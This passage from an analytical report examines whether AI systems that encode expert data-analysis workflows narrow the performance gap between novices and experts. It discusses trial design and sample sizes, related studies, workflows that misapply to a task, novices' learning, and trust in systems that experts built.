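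Two checks partly ease concerns about the scoring. Grok, a model from another company, produced a similar pattern, and experienced tutors mostly agreed with GPT-4o's scores, though more closely on caring than on usefulness.

A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded people who failed a question about the guidance they had read. Of the roughly 100 people recruited for each group, 99 remained in the group without guidance and between 85 and 94 in the others. Removing careless readers only from the groups with something to read would make guidance look better. This matters less when comparing the four kinds of guidance with each other.

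The experts received no guidance, and their replies came from the earlier research. The last row therefore compares guided novices with unguided experts, and even so its range includes an expert lead of 0.6 points.

### No direct test in data analysis

No published trial in data analysis appears to have tested novices and experts with both a plain model and an encoded workflow. At Siemens, Ulan uulu and colleagues had only one non-expert try the finished agent.

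The study closest to this question tested Dango, a system that uses a language model to help people clean and reshape tables. *Dango* (2025) reports that novices and experts both averaged 1.67 attempts per task and took about the same time on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, which involved conditional changes to the data and a statistical test, experts took just over two minutes and novices almost seven.

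The researchers conclude that Dango narrows the gap between novices and experts. But easy tasks would also produce a small gap, so testing that conclusion requires measuring the gap when people work without Dango. The seventh task is also closer to the kind of work people want an expert for.

### A trial with four groups

The question could be settled by a trial that randomly gives half of the novices and half of the experts a plain model, and gives the other half of each the encoded system. Everyone should have the same underlying model, files and time. If Eₚ and Nₚ are the experts' and novices' average scores with the plain model, and Eₛ and Nₛ their scores with the system, the quantity to estimate is

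D = (Eₚ − Nₚ) − (Eₛ − Nₛ)

A positive D means that the system narrows the gap. Three invented results show why a report should give all four averages as well:

| Result | Novices, plain → system | Experts, plain → system | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices catch up | 50 → 65 | 75 → 80 | 10 |
| Everyone gains equally | 50 → 60 | 75 → 85 | 0 |
| Experts get worse | 50 → 55 | 75 → 70 | 10 |

The first and third results have the same D, but few clinics would want the third. Benchmarks of agents can't rule out the second.

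Such a trial has to be large. If each group has n people and scores have a standard deviation of σ, each group's average has a variance of σ²/n. D combines four averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n. The system's average effect on everyone (its main effect) is half the sum of the two gains, and its variance is σ²/n. D therefore has twice the standard error, and detecting it takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

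With a standard deviation of 15 points, a study needs about 71 people per group, or 284 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a main effect of 5 points. To have the same chance of detecting a D of 5 points, it needs about 283 per group, or more than 1,100 in total. Finding that many experts willing to spend an afternoon on someone else's data would be difficult.

The fourfold figure applies only when the two effects are the same size. If the system helps novices by 10 points and experts not at all, the main effect is 5 and D is 10, so the same sample size is enough to detect both. If novices gain 10 points and experts gain 6, the main effect is 8 and D is 4, so detecting D takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect.

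Having everyone work once with each version would help, because each person would serve as their own comparison. If people's two scores have a correlation of 0.6, about 230 people would be enough to detect a D of 5 points. But separate groups avoid the risk that someone who starts with the encoded system will learn its steps and keep using them with the plain model, which would hide part of the effect.

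Graders should check whether the analysis is right without knowing who did it or which version they used. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals doing a data-analysis task with an agent. Expertise had more effect on whether the result was valid and the person could defend it than on whether it looked complete. A grader who looked only at the report might therefore miss most of the gap between novices and experts. The participating experts also shouldn't be the ones whose practice was encoded in the system, since they would find it unusually easy to use.

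### When the workflow doesn't fit the task

One objection to giving novices an expert's workflow is that they may not recognize when it doesn't apply. The clinics' workflow counts each appointment once, so it removes repeated reminder messages. Suppose a new assistant uses it to calculate the cost of the messages. If the phone system sent 800 messages for 600 appointments, at 5 cents a message, the correct answer is $40, but the workflow would give $30. A senior analyst would probably notice the error at once, but the new assistant would have little reason to doubt a result from a trusted procedure.

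Encoded workflows can hurt an agent's results even when no novice is involved. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested an agent on business planning problems, such as scheduling work or allocating resources. Skills written by experts improved its results on hard tasks but worsened them on easier ones, and overall they turned more passes into failures than failures into passes. Following the procedure could also make the agent more confident without making it more correct.

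A reply is that the system can hold back when it has nothing reliable to offer. The software company's assistant made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic. Chats on the rarest topics still became about 11 percent shorter, much like those on the most common ones, so unusual problems don't seem to have tripped people up. (The researchers had no success rates by topic, only times.)

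That kind of restraint is harder to build for data analysis. The question about message costs uses the same table and columns as the question about missed appointments, so the software would not detect it as unfamiliar. The builder can add "not for counting messages" to the workflow's conditions, but only after thinking of the exception or seeing someone run into it. In the four-group trial, perhaps a quarter of the tasks should look like ordinary uses of the workflow but require something else. If D is positive on the ordinary tasks and negative on these, the system helps novices only if someone else decides when to use it.

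### Whether novices learn the task

Another objection is that novices may get better results without improving their own skills. BCG's consultants, for example, did no better on a later test after using ChatGPT.

The support workers provide the best evidence on the other side, because their assistant sometimes broke down. During these outages, workers who had been using it still finished chats about 15 to 25 percent faster than before they first got it. They showed little improvement during outages after one month with the assistant, but a clear improvement after three. Only workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement.

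Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and faster chats aren't necessarily better. The workers also had good conditions for learning, because they read each suggestion, sent it and saw within a minute how the customer reacted. An analyst whose agent silently removes duplicate rows sees neither the step nor its effect. If the clinics want novices to learn, the workflow should probably show each check and the reason for it, even though this takes longer to read.

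The tutoring studies add little evidence about lasting skill. After the Tutor CoPilot trial, tutors who had used the tool rated their own effectiveness at helping with mistakes no higher than the control group rated theirs, and Wang and colleagues leave the question of lasting skill to future research. Cho and colleagues tested people in only one short session.

Although some managers may not mind if novices never learn the task as long as the results are good, someone who understands it has to notice when the workflow is out of date. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise a similar concern about the best workers, who followed the assistant more over time although it slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If these workers stop working out their own solutions, there will be fewer good examples to train the next version of the assistant on.

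### Trust in a system that experts built

Novices may also check a system less if they know that experts built it, for example from a label such as "built by our senior analysts". *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* found that novices already tended to paste in and accept what the agent gave them, while experts broke up its plans and questioned its output.

The support workers at the software company used about 38 percent of the suggestions they received, and the share was similar across skill levels. At Alibaba, the weakest workers used the assistant about twice as often as the strongest, which was reasonable if they gained the most from it.

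More trust can even be good for novices, if the system deserves it. In the earlier example of checking, a novice who checked a model that was right 80 percent of the time reached an accuracy of only 77.8 percent. Suppose an encoded system is right 90 percent of the time on tasks that fit it and 50 percent on tasks that don't, and the novice accepts everything. If a share s of the tasks don't fit, the novice's accuracy is

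0.9(1 − s) + 0.5s = 0.9 − 0.4s

The novice's accuracy is higher than 77.8 percent as long as fewer than about 30 percent of the tasks fall outside the workflow. With 10 percent outside, it is 86 percent. Complete trust could therefore leave the novice better off on average, though half of the answers on tasks outside the workflow would be wrong and the novice would catch none of these errors.

These numbers are invented, and they don't show whether an expert label changes how people behave. A simple experiment could test this by giving all participants the same system and the same outputs, telling half of them that senior analysts built the system, and counting how many planted errors each half accepts.
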